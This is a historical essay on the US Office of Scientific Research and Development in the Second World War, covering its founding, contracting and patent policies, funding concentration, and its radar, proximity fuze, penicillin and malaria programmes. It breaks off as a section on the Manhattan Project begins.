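After a year the NDRC had three obvious gaps. Its job was to show that a device was practical and useful and then hand it to the armed services, so it had little part in the engineering that turns a prototype into equipment. It did no medical research, although in most earlier wars disease had killed more American servicemen than wounds had. It also had no good way to coordinate its work with research in the services or at NACA.

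Bush lobbied hard for a stronger arrangement, according to *The Manhattan Project*. The result was Roosevelt's *Executive Order 8807* (1941), which the president signed on 28 June. It placed the new agency, OSRD, in the Executive Office of the President and dealt with each gap:

- **Development:** OSRD was to develop research results and apply them to defence, as well as support the research itself.
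- **Medicine:** a medical committee, the CMR, joined the NDRC inside the new office. Four of its seven members were presidential appointees, and the other three came from the medical staffs of the Army, the Navy and the Public Health Service.
- **Coordination:** OSRD could review the services' research programmes and advise them on how their plans fitted into the national effort. An Advisory Council brought together Bush, the chairmen of NACA, the NDRC and the CMR, and one representative each from the Army and the Navy.

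OSRD still could not give the Army or Navy orders, but Bush gained a good deal of power within the office. The NDRC, now led by Conant, had been able to sign contracts itself, but from then on it could only recommend them to Bush, the director of OSRD.

Bush had been reluctant to take on medicine. He thought medical men had more feuds than other people, and he agreed only after being assured that Roosevelt would back him in any fight with other agencies. A. N. Richards, a pharmacologist at the University of Pennsylvania, chaired the Committee on Medical Research (CMR).

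OSRD depended on Congress for its money, and this caused a problem within weeks. Congress was late in passing the annual appropriations in July 1941, so MIT's radar laboratory could not be sure of paying its key staff. MIT's trustees guaranteed half a million dollars of the staff's salaries, and John D. Rockefeller Jr. personally guaranteed another half million. Congress soon provided the funds, and Baxter says it was generous from then on.

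OSRD's budget rose from $6.2 million in 1940–41, when it was still the NDRC, to $39.6 million in 1941–42 and $142.5 million in 1942–43. Some of this growth was under way before Pearl Harbor. According to Owens's figures, the estimate for 1941–42 rose from $11 million in April 1941 to almost $26 million in August. By mid-1946 the office had spent more than $536 million on research and development.

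As the work grew, Bush and his colleagues reorganised the NDRC in December 1942, replacing its original divisions with eighteen new ones, plus two panels and two special sections, one for uranium and one for the proximity fuze. Each division ran fairly independently under its own chief. OSRD also added offices to work with Allied researchers, to handle draft deferments for scientists and to send staff into the field.

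The office itself stayed small. Gross and Sampat put its peak at 850 full-time paid employees and 1,500 people in all, while Owens cites a 1947 letter that gives 1,000 paid staff and 400 unpaid. By either count, it had far fewer people than its largest contractor, the MIT radar laboratory, which employed about 4,000.

### Bush or the design?

Much of this history comes from people who ran the office or worked for it. Irvin Stewart, who wrote its administrative history, was the NDRC's executive secretary. Baxter was its official historian, and Bush wrote the forewords to his book. Conant and Bush published memoirs. Gross and Sampat rely partly on these accounts and warn that the writers may have had policy agendas.

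That warning seems justified. Baxter writes that the NDRC stayed free of the jurisdictional disputes that new agencies usually get into, but Allison found Bowen's December letter and the replies to it in the Navy's files. Allison is not neutral either, since he was writing for the laboratory that lost the argument. His account of the ten-minute meeting with Roosevelt relies on the memoir Bush published thirty years later. The orders, letters and budgets are much firmer evidence than anyone's explanation of why the office succeeded.

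Bush's personal standing is one explanation for the NDRC's quick start. Before joining, Conant wanted to know that Bush would be in charge. Senior officers already knew Bush from his work on ballistics, and Hopkins arranged for him to meet the president. Bowen, who also had a plan for centralising research, could not win over even his own service. The NDRC would probably have started more slowly under someone whom scientists, officers and the White House trusted less.

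Once the office existed, though, its powers and money seem to have mattered more. The best evidence comes from medicine, a field Bush had not wanted to enter. A year before the CMR existed, the National Research Council, the Academy's research arm, had set up expert committees on the medical problems of war. They hoped to start investigations but never had a budget. The CMR took over much the same structure, worked closely with the Council under contract, and could pay for research. The main difference was the money and the authority to spend it.

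Owens makes a similar comparison with the War Industries Board, which mobilised American industry in the First World War. Both bodies relied on well-connected private citizens, but the Board could do little more than advise, whereas OSRD could sign contracts. This comparison is less clear-cut because their circumstances also differed. OSRD started a year and a half before the United States entered the war, while the Board started months after American entry into a much shorter war. The country also had far more researchers by 1940.

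In May 1942 Bush became chairman of a joint committee on new weapons, which was meant to bring scientists into military planning. Conant had proposed that it report to the president, but it reported to the Joint Chiefs of Staff instead. Its radar subcommittee did influential work, but Baxter, who admired Bush, concedes that in fifty-nine meetings the main committee had no contact with the officers who drew up strategy. Bush was at the height of his reputation by then, but on this committee he had no budget for weapons research and did not report directly to Roosevelt.

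## How the office chose researchers and paid them

Bush had a research budget at OSRD and spent nearly all of it on outside laboratories. For each problem, his staff had to quickly find someone who could solve it and agree terms with a university or company that had often never taken federal research money.

### From a military problem to a contract

An invented case shows the usual steps, as Gross and Sampat reconstruct them. Suppose that in early 1942 naval officers complain that their radio sets keep failing on small boats. They take the problem to one of the NDRC's sections, a group of civilian specialists in the field. The idea could also have come from the scientists or from an Allied government. The section writes a short proposal with a plan of action, possible contractors, and an estimate of the cost and time.

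To find possible contractors, a section could consult a directory that people in the office called "the Bible". The NDRC had compiled it in the summer of 1940 by asking universities about their facilities, staff and current research. After Pearl Harbor it also surveyed industrial laboratories, mainly to find firms that could develop a device beyond the laboratory stage and perhaps manufacture it later. The section valued speed and quality over cost, and preferred a laboratory that would need few new people, buildings or instruments. After it chose one, the division head and the contractor wrote a formal proposal together.

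The NDRC voted on each proposal at its weekly meeting and sent it to Bush, who made the final decision. This could take less than a week, and Bush could approve a really urgent request on the spot. OSRD then sent the contractor a letter of intent, and work began. Irvin Stewart wrote that contractors "almost invariably" started this way, weeks or months before they signed a contract. MIT's radar researchers, for instance, began in November 1940, several months before MIT and the NDRC had a final contract.

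Contracts were short, often six months, with an informal understanding that OSRD would extend them if the work was going well. This presumably made it easier to drop a disappointing project, since OSRD only had to let the contract lapse.

Bush later wrote that most of the worthwhile programmes began in the sections, where specialists met officers who knew the problem in the field. He was praising his own organisation, but the procedure fits his description. His one firm condition was that a project should help win the current war, so he ranked the atomic bomb above advanced rockets, which he expected to matter in later wars. Most projects applied existing science. Conant thought basic research should be done before a crisis, but the office made an exception for fission.

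At the CMR, by contrast, laboratories proposed the projects. The CMR sent their applications to the National Research Council, where more than thirty committees, with hundreds of medical researchers in total, reviewed each one and gave it a letter grade. Army and Navy medical officers advised. The CMR usually funded what the reviewers recommended, again with Bush's approval. If nobody applied to work on an important problem, CMR members approached suitable researchers.

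Scientists now take this kind of peer review for granted. Richard Mandel, in a history of the practice, calls the CMR's version the first sustained, large-scale use of it in biomedicine. A laboratory with a good idea could be considered even if no official had thought to contact it. The NDRC relied much more on people its sections already knew. But the CMR could draw on the Council's existing committees, and the NDRC had no equivalent for radar or explosives.

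### What the contractor agreed to do

An ordinary government contract buys a specified product at an agreed price. That was no use for a device that nobody had yet invented, so OSRD bought research instead. The main clause of its contract had three features:

- The contractor agreed to carry out studies and experiments on a given problem. OSRD stated the objective only in general terms.
- OSRD did not dictate the method, so the researchers could change their approach without renegotiating the contract.
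- The contractor had to report its findings and conclusions by a set date. It did not have to deliver a working device.

The historian Daniel Fox describes the result as "part contract and part grant". Bush called the approach "giving a man his head" and saw no conflict between this freedom and an agreed objective. OSRD still monitored the work. In medicine, for example, the CMR circulated progress reports, brought investigators together and identified projects to end.

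This was a practical answer to the old quarrel over scientists' autonomy and public accountability. The government chose the problem and decided whether to renew the contract, and the scientists decided how to work. But the government paid as much for an honest failure as for a success, so a great deal depended on picking good people. Committee members wanted to be sure the work "would be well done", and a contractor's reputation could be enough to satisfy them, which gave well-known institutions an advantage.

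### Paying for the buildings as well as the scientists

OSRD reimbursed indirect costs, such as buildings and administration, as well as salaries and other research expenses. *Indirect Cost Recovery and American Innovation*, a brief from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, gives the indirect cost rates as 50 percent of salaries for universities and 100 percent for firms, which were expected to pay taxes. The American Institute of Physics' summary, *CRS Report* (1994), gives the university rate as "up to" 50 percent.

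If a university spent $20,000 on salaries and $10,000 on materials, OSRD would repay the $30,000 and add 50 percent of salaries, or $10,000, for overheads. The university would get $40,000 in all, while a firm with the same expenses would get $50,000. American universities today often negotiate overhead rates of 50 to 70 percent, but these apply to most direct costs, not just salaries. In this example, the university's $10,000 for overheads is only a third of its direct costs.

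The government wanted scientists to work in their own universities where possible, because moving them would have disrupted teaching and research. Gross and Sampat (2020) explain in *Organizing Crisis Innovation* that OSRD therefore used the universities' facilities and offered to cover the overheads on a "no gain, no loss" basis. If it had paid only for salaries and materials, universities would have lost money on every contract, and the most on the largest ones. OSRD paid overheads at a flat rate, which IFP notes overpaid some universities and underpaid others. The flat rate let work begin without anyone having to calculate each university's true costs first.

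It is hard to say how much this persuaded universities. It at least removed a financial reason to refuse, but they also had other reasons to accept. Division heads were typically volunteers, and Conant thought people outdid themselves when friends and relatives were facing battle. By October 1941, two months before Pearl Harbor, OSRD research already involved 78 percent of the country's leading physicists and 52 percent of its leading chemists, judging by the directory *American Men of Science*. The office had therefore recruited most of them without an American declaration of war, though many scientists expected one by then.

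### Who would own the inventions

Companies objected to the NDRC's first patent clause, and several refused to sign. The clause let the government alone decide whether to patent an invention and who would own it, on the reasoning that the public should own what it had paid for.

Stewart set out the companies' case with the hypothetical example of a radio company that has spent years and a lot of its own money on receivers. The NDRC asks it to move its best engineers from their own projects to a military problem, at cost. The engineers come up with an improvement that the company might well have reached anyway, or that only slightly adapts one of its earlier inventions. The government could then take the patent, license it to a competitor and refuse the company a licence to use its own engineers' work.

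After long negotiations, the NDRC wrote a second clause, which people called the "long form" because it was wordy. They then called the first clause the "short form".

| | Short form | Long form |
|---|---|---|
| Who could own a patent | The government decided | The contractor had first rights |
| Who else could use the invention | Whoever the government chose to license | The government, free of charge, for military, naval and national defence purposes |
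| If the contractor did not want a patent | The choice was the government's anyway | The government could apply, and gave the contractor a free, non-exclusive licence |
| Main users | Large university laboratories for radar, rockets and submarine detection; medical research; fission, after a change of terms | Nearly all industrial contractors and many universities |

The NDRC wanted a free licence for every government purpose but had to settle for one limited to defence. It reserved the short form for contracts where the government supplied much of the equipment, staff or training. Medical researchers raised little objection because their profession already disapproved of patenting, especially for publicly funded work. The fission contracts began on the long form. When a bomb started to look possible, Roosevelt told Bush to arrange for the government to own the patents, and every contractor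 agreed to switch to the short form retroactively.

The most useful figures come from a critic, David Lloyd Kreeger, who had edited a 1947 report in which the Attorney General recommended that the government own or control all technology it paid for. In *The Control of Patent Rights Resulting from Federal Research*, Kreeger reports that OSRD took full patent rights in about a third of its contracts, which accounted for about two-thirds of its spending. It left the patents with the contractor in almost all its industrial contracts and about half its academic ones.

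He gives several reasons for that policy. A contractor who can keep the patents may prefer commercially promising projects to basic research, look for something patentable instead of the quickest solution, and keep progress secret from others in the field. Public money may also strengthen one company against its competitors. Bush accepted part of this argument for his own technical staff. OSRD made them hand over any inventions from their official work, and he explained that contractors trusted them partly because they were not seeking rights for themselves. He called it "inherently dangerous" to use commercial patent rights as an extra incentive for government employees.

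OSRD could probably have persuaded some companies to accept the short form too, but with more delay and perhaps the loss of other firms. The Army's Quartermaster Corps tried something similar for about six months before April 1945 and succeeded in about half of its development contracts. The Army and Navy were generally far more generous to contractors than OSRD was. The War Department placed over half a billion dollars' worth of research contracts from 1940 to 1945, and only 37 of them gave the government full ownership. Of about 2,350 Navy research contracts, apparently none did. People who accuse the wartime government of giving away publicly funded inventions therefore have a better case against the armed services than against Bush.

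### Where the money went

OSRD distributed $536 million through over 2,500 contracts, an average of about $214,000 each. But *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) counts 2,254 contracts with 461 contractors in the office's archives, which would raise the average to about $238,000.

The office's funding varied enormously across contracts and contractors. The Committee on Medical Research authorised nearly $25 million for about 570 contracts, or roughly $43,000 each. MIT received $106.8 million, 94 percent of it for radar. The next largest contractor, the California Institute of Technology, received $76.6 million, almost entirely for rockets and guided missiles.

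| Recipients | Share of contract money |
|---|---|
| MIT | 23.1% of OSRD's total |
| MIT, Caltech and Harvard together | 46.0% of OSRD's total |
| Ten largest university contractors | 61.5% of OSRD's total |
| Ten largest industrial contractors | 12.5% of OSRD's total |
| Ten leading states, NDRC contracts | 93.8% of the NDRC's total |
| Ten leading states, CMR contracts | 88.7% of the CMR's total |

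Massachusetts, California and New York together took almost three-quarters of the NDRC's money.

Much of this concentration followed from how the office chose contractors. Its sections generally approached a contractor directly instead of holding an open competition. The committee's members had filled the first posts largely with people they knew, and those people then chose the contractors. MIT, Harvard and Caltech, the three biggest recipients, all had someone on the original committee. MIT had advantages for radar work, but Gross and Sampat acknowledge that its ties to Bush and Compton may have helped too. Stewart says the leaders expected criticism for concentrating the money but went ahead because speed mattered more.

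Harley Kilgore, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, criticised OSRD for favouring big business and a few universities, neglecting small firms, independent inventors and less prestigious universities, and letting many contractors keep their patents. He thought this slowed wartime research and distributed its benefits unfairly. Witnesses told his Senate committee that OSRD was leaving some of the country's research capacity unused.

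Kilgore was right about the universities. The charge about big business is weaker, at least for OSRD, since its ten largest industrial contractors together received less than Caltech did. The state figures exaggerate how narrow the effort was, because the big laboratories recruited scientists from all over the country, whose salaries counted as spending in Massachusetts or California. But only people the recruiters had heard of could move to Cambridge to work on radar.

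It is much harder to judge whether a wider search would have produced better weapons, since nobody ran one. The office's choice seems reasonable for the most urgent problems, because building up one strong laboratory was probably faster than assessing fifty unfamiliar ones. The case for that choice is less convincing for smaller, separable projects, and the CMR managed to review outside applications during the same war. Even so, ten states received almost as large a share of the CMR's money as of the NDRC's, which suggests that open applications alone would not have spread the funds very widely.

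### Was the contract system America's advantage over Britain?

The entrepreneur Steve Blank argues that the choice of whether to use universities for weapons research shaped American and British technology for decades. On his account, Churchill's science adviser, the Oxford physicist Frederick Lindemann, trusted government laboratories and kept weapons research there. The Telecommunications Research Establishment worked on radar, the Admiralty Research Laboratory on sonar and the Royal Aircraft Establishment on jet fighters. Companies then manufactured what the laboratories developed. British universities supplied people but, Blank says, "had no role in weapons development". Bush distrusted government laboratories and put universities in charge. After the war, Blank says, American universities became the centres of new industries while Britain's early lead disappeared.

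The contrast is real but overstated. Physicists at the University of Birmingham built the cavity magnetron, a compact source of powerful microwaves. British scientists brought it to the United States in 1940, and American radar then depended on it. Frisch and Peierls were at the same university when they made their estimate for a uranium bomb.

Blank also overstates the universities' role in the American effort. He says OSRD gave leading universities $9 billion in today's money, but that was roughly its total research spending, and about a third went to industry. He is right that the United States relied heavily on outside research. According to Kreeger, OSRD and the War and Navy Departments together spent $1.7 billion on research and development during the war, more than 80 percent of it through outside contracts, but industrial laboratories, rather than universities, got most of the contract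 money.

His claim about the postwar years is harder to test because the two countries differed in so many other ways. Blank himself mentions that Britain was close to bankruptcy, cut its military laboratories severely after 1945 and had no plans for further investment, while the United States had abundant capital and a huge domestic market. He also blames the Labour government's nationalisations. Any of these factors could have held Britain back even if Lindemann had given every project to a university.

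Penicillin does not fit Blank's argument well. A university laboratory at Oxford was the first to purify the drug, the kind of academic contribution he thinks Britain lacked. But the Oxford team could not make enough for human tests or get British drug companies to do it in wartime, so in 1941 it looked for help in the United States. In this case Britain was short of industrial capacity, which a different research system would not have supplied.

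The evidence that the money mattered is better. Gross and Sampat compared American patents with British and French ones and found that American patenting pulled ahead after the war in the technologies OSRD had backed most heavily, with no sign of this beforehand. That supports Blank's broader point that wartime research changed what the country was good at. But it does not show that universities were the reason, because the comparison measures how much OSRD did in each technology, not what kind of laboratory did the work.

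Blank is most enthusiastic about the repayment of overheads, which he calls the "secret sauce" that let American universities build world-class laboratories. But the funding of medical research after the war doesn't fit this explanation well. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which took over much of OSRD's medical research, at first limited overheads to 8 percent of a project's total cost. On the $30,000 of salaries and materials in the earlier example, that would have allowed a university about $2,600 for overheads, compared with the $10,000 OSRD paid. According to IFP, the NIH raised the limit to 15 percent in 1958 and 20 percent in 1963, and moved to individually negotiated rates only after Congress conceded in 1966 that the limits were too tight. The Office of Naval Research did try to cover universities' full costs from 1947, so Blank's explanation may fit military research better.

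## How the office ran its radar, penicillin and malaria programmes

OSRD's contracts did not prescribe a method, so the people running each programme had to decide how many approaches to try and how many laboratories to involve. For radar, they built up one very large laboratory at MIT. For malaria, they gathered compounds from more than a hundred firms and institutions. For penicillin, drug companies paid for most of the development themselves, and the CMR's main job was to get them to cooperate.

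### Radar

Before the war, engineers already knew how to detect aircraft by sending out radio waves and picking up the reflections. Microwaves could make radar sets much better, because a small antenna can focus them into a narrow beam. In the summer of 1940, the NDRC's microwave committee, headed by Alfred Loomis, a wealthy lawyer turned physicist, surveyed the field and found that nobody in the United States could generate microwaves with enough power. The best American source, a tube called the klystron, produced about one watt at a wavelength of 10 centimetres.

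In September a British mission under Sir Henry Tizard arrived to exchange military secrets. It brought the cavity magnetron from Birmingham, which produced about 15 kilowatts at the same wavelength when Bell Laboratories tested it. According to MIT News, the mission originally aimed to get Americans to mass-produce the device. Inventors in France, Russia and Japan had made cavity magnetrons earlier, but nobody had pursued them, according to IEEE AESS's *The History Column* (2019).

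Loomis's committee and the British visitors spent three weeks planning a research programme. They wanted a radar for night fighters first, then a long-range navigation system and a radar to aim anti-aircraft guns. The committee chose MIT as the site because it had some microwave specialists, could attract more, and was close to the sea and an airport for testing. Karl Compton, MIT's president, was reluctant to host the laboratory and took no part in the formal decision, so simple favouritism is a less convincing explanation for MIT's radar money.

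Work began in November 1940 with about 20 scientists under Lee DuBridge, a physicist from the University of Rochester. They called the place the Radiation Laboratory, or Rad Lab, so that outsiders would think it did nuclear physics. It had 3,897 employees at its peak in August 1945, and 69 academic institutions were represented on its staff. (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, its successor, gives the peak as 3,500.)

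The Rad Lab improved its sets step by step:

- On 4 January 1941 a set on an MIT roof picked up echoes from the Boston skyline. It used one antenna to send and another to receive, which would not work in an aircraft.
- Within a week the staff had built a switch that protected the delicate receiver from each outgoing pulse, so that one antenna could do both jobs.
- In March they flew a set in a bomber. On a flight later that month it detected surfaced submarines three miles away, a use they had not planned for.
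- In July a British radar scientist came to ask for more work on submarines, and DuBridge began to shift people away from the night-fighter project.

The gun radar also began as an experimental set mounted on a truck. It did so well in Army tests that the Signal Corps ordered 1,256 copies in April 1942, under the name SCR-584.

This way of working favoured a single laboratory. A change to a radar's transmitter can affect its antenna, receiver and display, so the people designing them need to talk constantly. According to Gross and Sampat, when someone proposed dividing the Rad Lab among several universities, the NDRC decided that this would make it less efficient and harder to secure and coordinate. But the office did have a separate group work on jamming enemy radar, which had different aims and stricter secrecy. That group moved to Harvard in 1942 and grew to about 800 people. The Rad Lab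 received about 65 percent of the office's radar money, and the rest paid for work at other universities and companies.

At first the scientists expected to hand a working model to a manufacturer and move on. They soon found that a factory could copy a set exactly and still produce one that performed badly. Few companies had experience with microwaves, and one parts supplier had previously made car locks. Manufacturers therefore sent engineers to the Rad Lab to learn about a device before they produced it. In urgent cases a model shop built small batches by hand. For example, General Electric had an order for 100 long-range early-warning radars but could not deliver any before 1945, so the Rad Lab built five itself. Those five were the only ones available during the war, and one helped direct fighters on D-Day.

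Officers were closely involved throughout, and by early 1945 about fifty visited the Rad Lab on an average day. DuBridge later wrote that his staff tried to anticipate military needs as well as fill orders, and often had to work hard to persuade the services to accept a new radar set.

The office also sent scientists to the front. Military testers working without experts had often misused new devices or drawn the wrong conclusions from their trials. A scientist on the spot could fix early faults before the troops lost confidence in a device, and stop them from using it for jobs it could not do. From September 1943 the Rad Lab had a branch in Britain, which grew to about 100 people, most of them at air bases.

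By 1945 the American military had bought more than $3 billion worth of radar. MIT Lincoln Laboratory attributes about half of that to Rad Lab designs and credits airborne radar with turning the battle against German submarines in the Allies' favour. U-boats sank 117 Allied ships in November 1942 but only 9 in September and October 1943 combined. Aircraft with radar destroyed 25 U-boats in those two months. By then the Allies also had more escorts and long-range aircraft, and codebreakers were reading German naval signals, so radar was not the only cause of the change. Better evidence of radar's own effect comes from early 1942, when Army aircraft without it flew 8,000 hours and attacked only four U-boats.

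### The proximity fuze

Anti-aircraft gunners needed a shell to explode at the right moment as well as to be aimed accurately. They set a time fuze before firing, and a slight error made the shell burst too far from the aircraft to harm it. In the summer of 1940 the Navy asked Section T, an NDRC group based at the Carnegie Institution, for a fuze that would sense its target. According to the Naval Historical Center's *Radio Proximity (VT) Fuzes*, the group could consider fuzes that used radio, sound, light, static electricity or infrared, for bombs, rockets or shells.

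British researchers had promising fuzes for bombs and rockets but thought that nobody could make one during the war that was tough enough to fire from a gun, which Section T tried to do anyway. By the spring of 1941, radio fuzes looked the most promising for shells, and the section dropped the other types. Another NDRC group developed both radio and light-sensitive fuzes. The light-sensitive type looked easier to make but worked only in daylight. The office kept work on it going until October 1943, when it was certain that radio fuzes could meet every requirement.

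The radio fuze sends out a continuous signal. An aircraft reflects some of it back at a slightly different frequency, because the shell and the aircraft are moving relative to each other. Together, the two signals produce a low-frequency signal that grows stronger as the shell nears the aircraft. When this signal reaches a set strength, it triggers the detonator.

The fuze's principle was simple, but it was difficult to make vacuum tubes that survived being fired from a gun. The researchers dropped hearing-aid tubes onto concrete and armour plate, then fired them from a homemade gun in a farmyard and dug them up to see what had broken. In January 1942 slightly more than half of the fuzes in a test worked, which the office considered good enough to bring in a manufacturer. Full production began in September, after the cruiser *Cleveland* had fired the fuzes successfully at drones. The cruiser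 *Helena* shot down a Japanese aircraft with them in January 1943.

Improvements continued for the rest of the war. Batteries went bad in tropical heat, ocean waves set off shells fired at low-flying aircraft, and air friction melted a soldered joint in the nose. According to Defense Media Network, Section T's staff also inspected factories, closed several for poor components, and trained users at the front.

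Navy analysts who compared action reports estimated that the fuze made anti-aircraft fire about three times as effective as time fuzes. NavWeaps, a naval history site, gives three to four times for the Pacific, and Invention & Technology's *Deadly Accuracy* gives six times by the end of the war. The Navy's figure seems the safest, since its analysts noted that the result depended on how accurately the guns were aimed, and aiming was improving too. Even in a favourable estimate, 20 to 30 percent of new fuzes failed in tests.

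### Penicillin

Penicillin killed bacteria that other drugs could not, but the mould produced very little of it. Howard Florey, the head of the Oxford team, came to the United States in 1941 needing someone to make more. A. N. Richards promised him that the CMR would do everything it could, although many doubted that large-scale production was possible.

Companies could try to grow the mould in quantity and extract the penicillin, or chemists could try to work out the structure of the molecule and make it without the mould. Richards's committee pursued both methods and organised them very differently.

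The CMR chose nine firms, two universities and the Department of Agriculture to work on the synthetic drug. Several leading firms were already working on synthesis, so the CMR gave them token contracts that provided no money. These contracts mainly let the participants share information and license each other's inventions.

Growing the mould was more a production problem than a research problem, and the United States had a head start. Companies already grew moulds in large vats to make citric acid for soft drinks and canned food. Pfizer had done so since 1919, according to *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History*. The Department of Agriculture's laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, had similar experience and made two big improvements:

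- Its researchers fed the mould corn steep liquor, a cheap waste product of starch manufacture. The National WWII Museum (2017) puts the resulting growth at about 500 times what the British had achieved.
- They tested other strains and found one on a mouldy cantaloupe from a local market that produced six times as much penicillin as Fleming's original, as *The Discovery of Penicillin* reports.

The drug companies were reluctant at first. In late 1941 the CMR brought Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle together with Bush and the Peoria laboratory. According to MIT Technology Review, several industry leaders agreed to pool their efforts ten days after Pearl Harbor. The committee passed technical information between the companies, arranged antitrust protection and helped them get scarce equipment, but the companies used their own money.

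Doctors took part through a rationing scheme. The companies let the CMR control clinical testing while penicillin was scarce. Its advisers sent the drug free to hospitals, required a detailed report on each case, and eventually collected reports on more than 10,000 patients. The military also tested it on wounded soldiers. The results gave the armed forces reason to want far more, and the War Production Board, which controlled industrial materials, then recruited about 20 firms to build large plants.

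A patient needed roughly a million units, so the output figures convert easily into courses of treatment.

| Period | Monthly output in units | Patients it could treat |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 10 million | 10 |
| 1942 | 40 million | 40 |
| December 1943, as published | 425 million | 425 |
| June 1944 | 117.5 billion | 117,500 |
| June 1945 | Nearly 650 billion | Nearly 650,000 |

These figures come from Gross and Sampat, but the date for the 425 million units is probably wrong. According to HistoryNet, output in 1943 was 21 billion units, an average of 1.75 billion a month, and production was rising fast that year. Time's *Science* column reported in 1944 that output in May of that year was 100 billion units, 250 times as much as a year earlier, which implies 400 million in May 1943. The 425 million units therefore probably date from mid-1943. Output still grew about 1,500-fold, but over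 about two years instead of eighteen months.

The price of 100,000 units of penicillin fell from $20 to less than $1, which cut the cost of treating a typical patient from $200 to less than $10. American companies had 2.3 million doses ready for D-Day, and the Army received 85 percent of the country's output in 1944.

The office's attempt to synthesise penicillin failed. Some chemists had promised results within months, but in December 1943 Scientific American's *Penicillin Poses Production Problems* reported that they still did not know the drug's composition. They had trouble getting enough penicillin to study, and British and American teams did not share information well. The office closed the programme once the mould was producing enough of the drug, though the chemistry helped researchers develop partly synthetic penicillins in the 1950s.

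The search for a synthetic drug may also have delayed the natural one, because the more seriously companies took the chemists' promises, the less reason they had to invest in fermentation plants. Suppose a plant costs $1.5 million and will earn $400,000 a year for five years, or $2 million in all, which makes it worth building. But if there is an even chance that a cheap synthetic drug will make the plant worthless after one year, its expected earnings fall to $1.2 million, halfway between $2 million and $400,000, and a company would lose money on average by building it.

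The numbers in this example are invented, and the evidence that the prospect of synthesis slowed investment is weak. Gross and Sampat, citing the historian Peter Neushul, say only that it "allegedly" did. Output grew so fast in 1944 that any delay probably lasted only months, though months mattered in a war. A fairly direct remedy was for the government to take on some of the risk, and it did help pay for plant construction through the Defense Plant Corporation.

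### Malaria

Doctors could already treat malaria effectively with quinine, which comes from the bark of the cinchona tree. Japan captured Java in 1942 and cut off nearly all the American quinine supply, just as large numbers of troops were going to malarial regions. General Douglas MacArthur complained that for every division facing the enemy, he had to count on two more being in hospital or convalescing.

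American firms were also making a German drug, atabrine, by a slightly different process from the German one. It could discolour the skin and upset the stomach, and it had a reputation for reducing virility. Soldiers did not want to take it, and their generals hesitated to make them. Nobody knew whether the side effects came from the drug itself or from the American process.

The CMR studied this question while looking for alternatives. Universities and firms across the country supplied and tested compounds, while a central board that included Army and Navy members set priorities. The military members told researchers about problems in the field and arranged trials of promising drugs. A central survey catalogued the results so that laboratories could learn from each other.

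Getting companies to share was harder in the malaria programme than in the natural penicillin programme, because a new antimalarial could be valuable property. The survey let firms submit some compounds in confidence. William Mansfield Clark, who led the malaria programme, was keen to protect the firms' interests, whereas Bush and Richards wanted more disclosure. Many firms never signed a formal contract, possibly because of the patent terms.

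The malaria programme tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people, but atabrine was the drug that protected the troops. In 1943 researchers established that it was safe and effective, and MacArthur more or less ordered his men to take it. Malaria cases had fallen sharply by 1944. Chloroquine, the most important drug to come out of the search, arrived too late for the war but transformed malaria treatment afterwards.

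*War and Disease* (Tognotti 2009), a review of Leo Slater's history of the malaria programme, compares the programme's place in biomedicine to the Manhattan Project's in physics. The comparison fits its ambition but could mislead readers about why the programme helped the troops. They benefited from careful work on atabrine, a drug already on the market, and from a general willing to enforce its use. The wide search for other drugs was still a reasonable precaution in 1942, when atabrine might have proved too toxic.

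### Experiments on prisoners and patients

Some of the 80 drugs went to people who could not easily refuse. Gross and Sampat write that CMR contractors sometimes tested treatments, including antimalarials and an influenza vaccine, on prisoners and people in institutions, and that today's rules would forbid this.

Researchers needed human subjects because nobody could grow the most dangerous malaria parasite in a laboratory dish until 1976. *The human malaria-Aotus monkey model* explains that the only reliable sources of well-studied parasites for drug tests were monkeys, human volunteers and hospitals that gave malaria to patients with neurosyphilis, or syphilis of the nervous system. Doctors had adopted that treatment after the psychiatrist Julius Wagner-Jauregg published his findings on it, work that won him a Nobel Prize in 1927. They let the fever run and then, according to *Fast and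 fierce versus slow and smooth*, cured the malaria with quinine after 7 to 12 days.

None of this shows whether the subjects freely agreed. *Stakeholder-engaged research is necessary across the criminal-legal spectrum* describes how researchers historically recruited prisoners with large payments, time away from the cell block and the prospect of early parole. It lists malaria treatments among the results of unethical research on prisoners. A prisoner might have wanted to help the war effort, but his choice is hard to call free if it could affect how long he stayed in prison.

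Some of the CMR's speed in medicine came from weak protection of its research subjects. It had ready access to people whom a modern researcher could not use in the same way. Better administration would not reproduce that part of its speed today, and nobody should want it to.

### How many approaches, and how many laboratories

Running several approaches at once costs more but saves time. For example, a problem might have four independent approaches, each of which takes a year, costs $1 million and has a 30 percent chance of working. The chance that all four fail is 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent, so there is a 76 percent chance that at least one works. If the office starts all four together, it spends $4 million and has its answer in a year. If it tries them one at a time and stops at the first success, it has the same chance of success, but the search takes about two and a half years and costs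 about $2.5 million on average. Running them together therefore saves about a year and a half on average for an extra $1.5 million, which is a low price during a war but may be wasteful in peacetime.

Trying several approaches helps less if they are likely to fail for the same reason. Nine firms tried to synthesise penicillin, but their chances of success were not independent, because none could get far without knowing the molecule's structure.

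The Rad Lab improved a single design in steps, which is different from trying one approach after another. Its second antenna arrangement was better because its staff had learned from the first. Five teams each building a first version would have learned much less. Gross and Sampat suggest that radar suited this method because its science was more advanced, especially once Britain had supplied the magnetron.

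The cases suggest a rough rule:

- Concentrate the work in one place if its parts depend heavily on each other, as in a radar set. Spread it out if people can do the pieces separately and compare results on a common test, as with antimalarial compounds.
- Run approaches in parallel if nobody can tell which will work and delay is very costly. The office did this with five routes to bomb material.
- Once one approach clearly works, put most of the effort into improving it.

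The right number of approaches to pursue can change within a programme. Section T began with many kinds of fuze, chose a radio fuze for shells after less than a year, and then spent four years refining it. Parallel approaches can also interfere with each other, as may have happened among the penicillin companies. A government that funds every approach can accept that most will fail, but a company that has put its own money into one has reason to worry about the others.

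This rule comes from a handful of famous programmes, none of which was run both with and without it, so it is closer to sensible advice than a tested result. It also gives little help in deciding when to stop a line of research. The office dropped light-sensitive fuzes and synthetic penicillin once the alternatives were good enough. If it had applied the same standard to antimalarials, it could have ended the search for new ones in 1943, when atabrine proved adequate, and chloroquine might have taken years longer to reach patients.

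## From the Uranium Committee to the Manhattan Project

For its first year and a half, the NDRC treated uranium as a minor programme. It spent far more on radar, a proven technology, than on a bomb that might not work. The push to build a bomb followed a report by British physicists and came in late 1941, two years after Sachs took Einstein's letter to the White House.

### Two slow years

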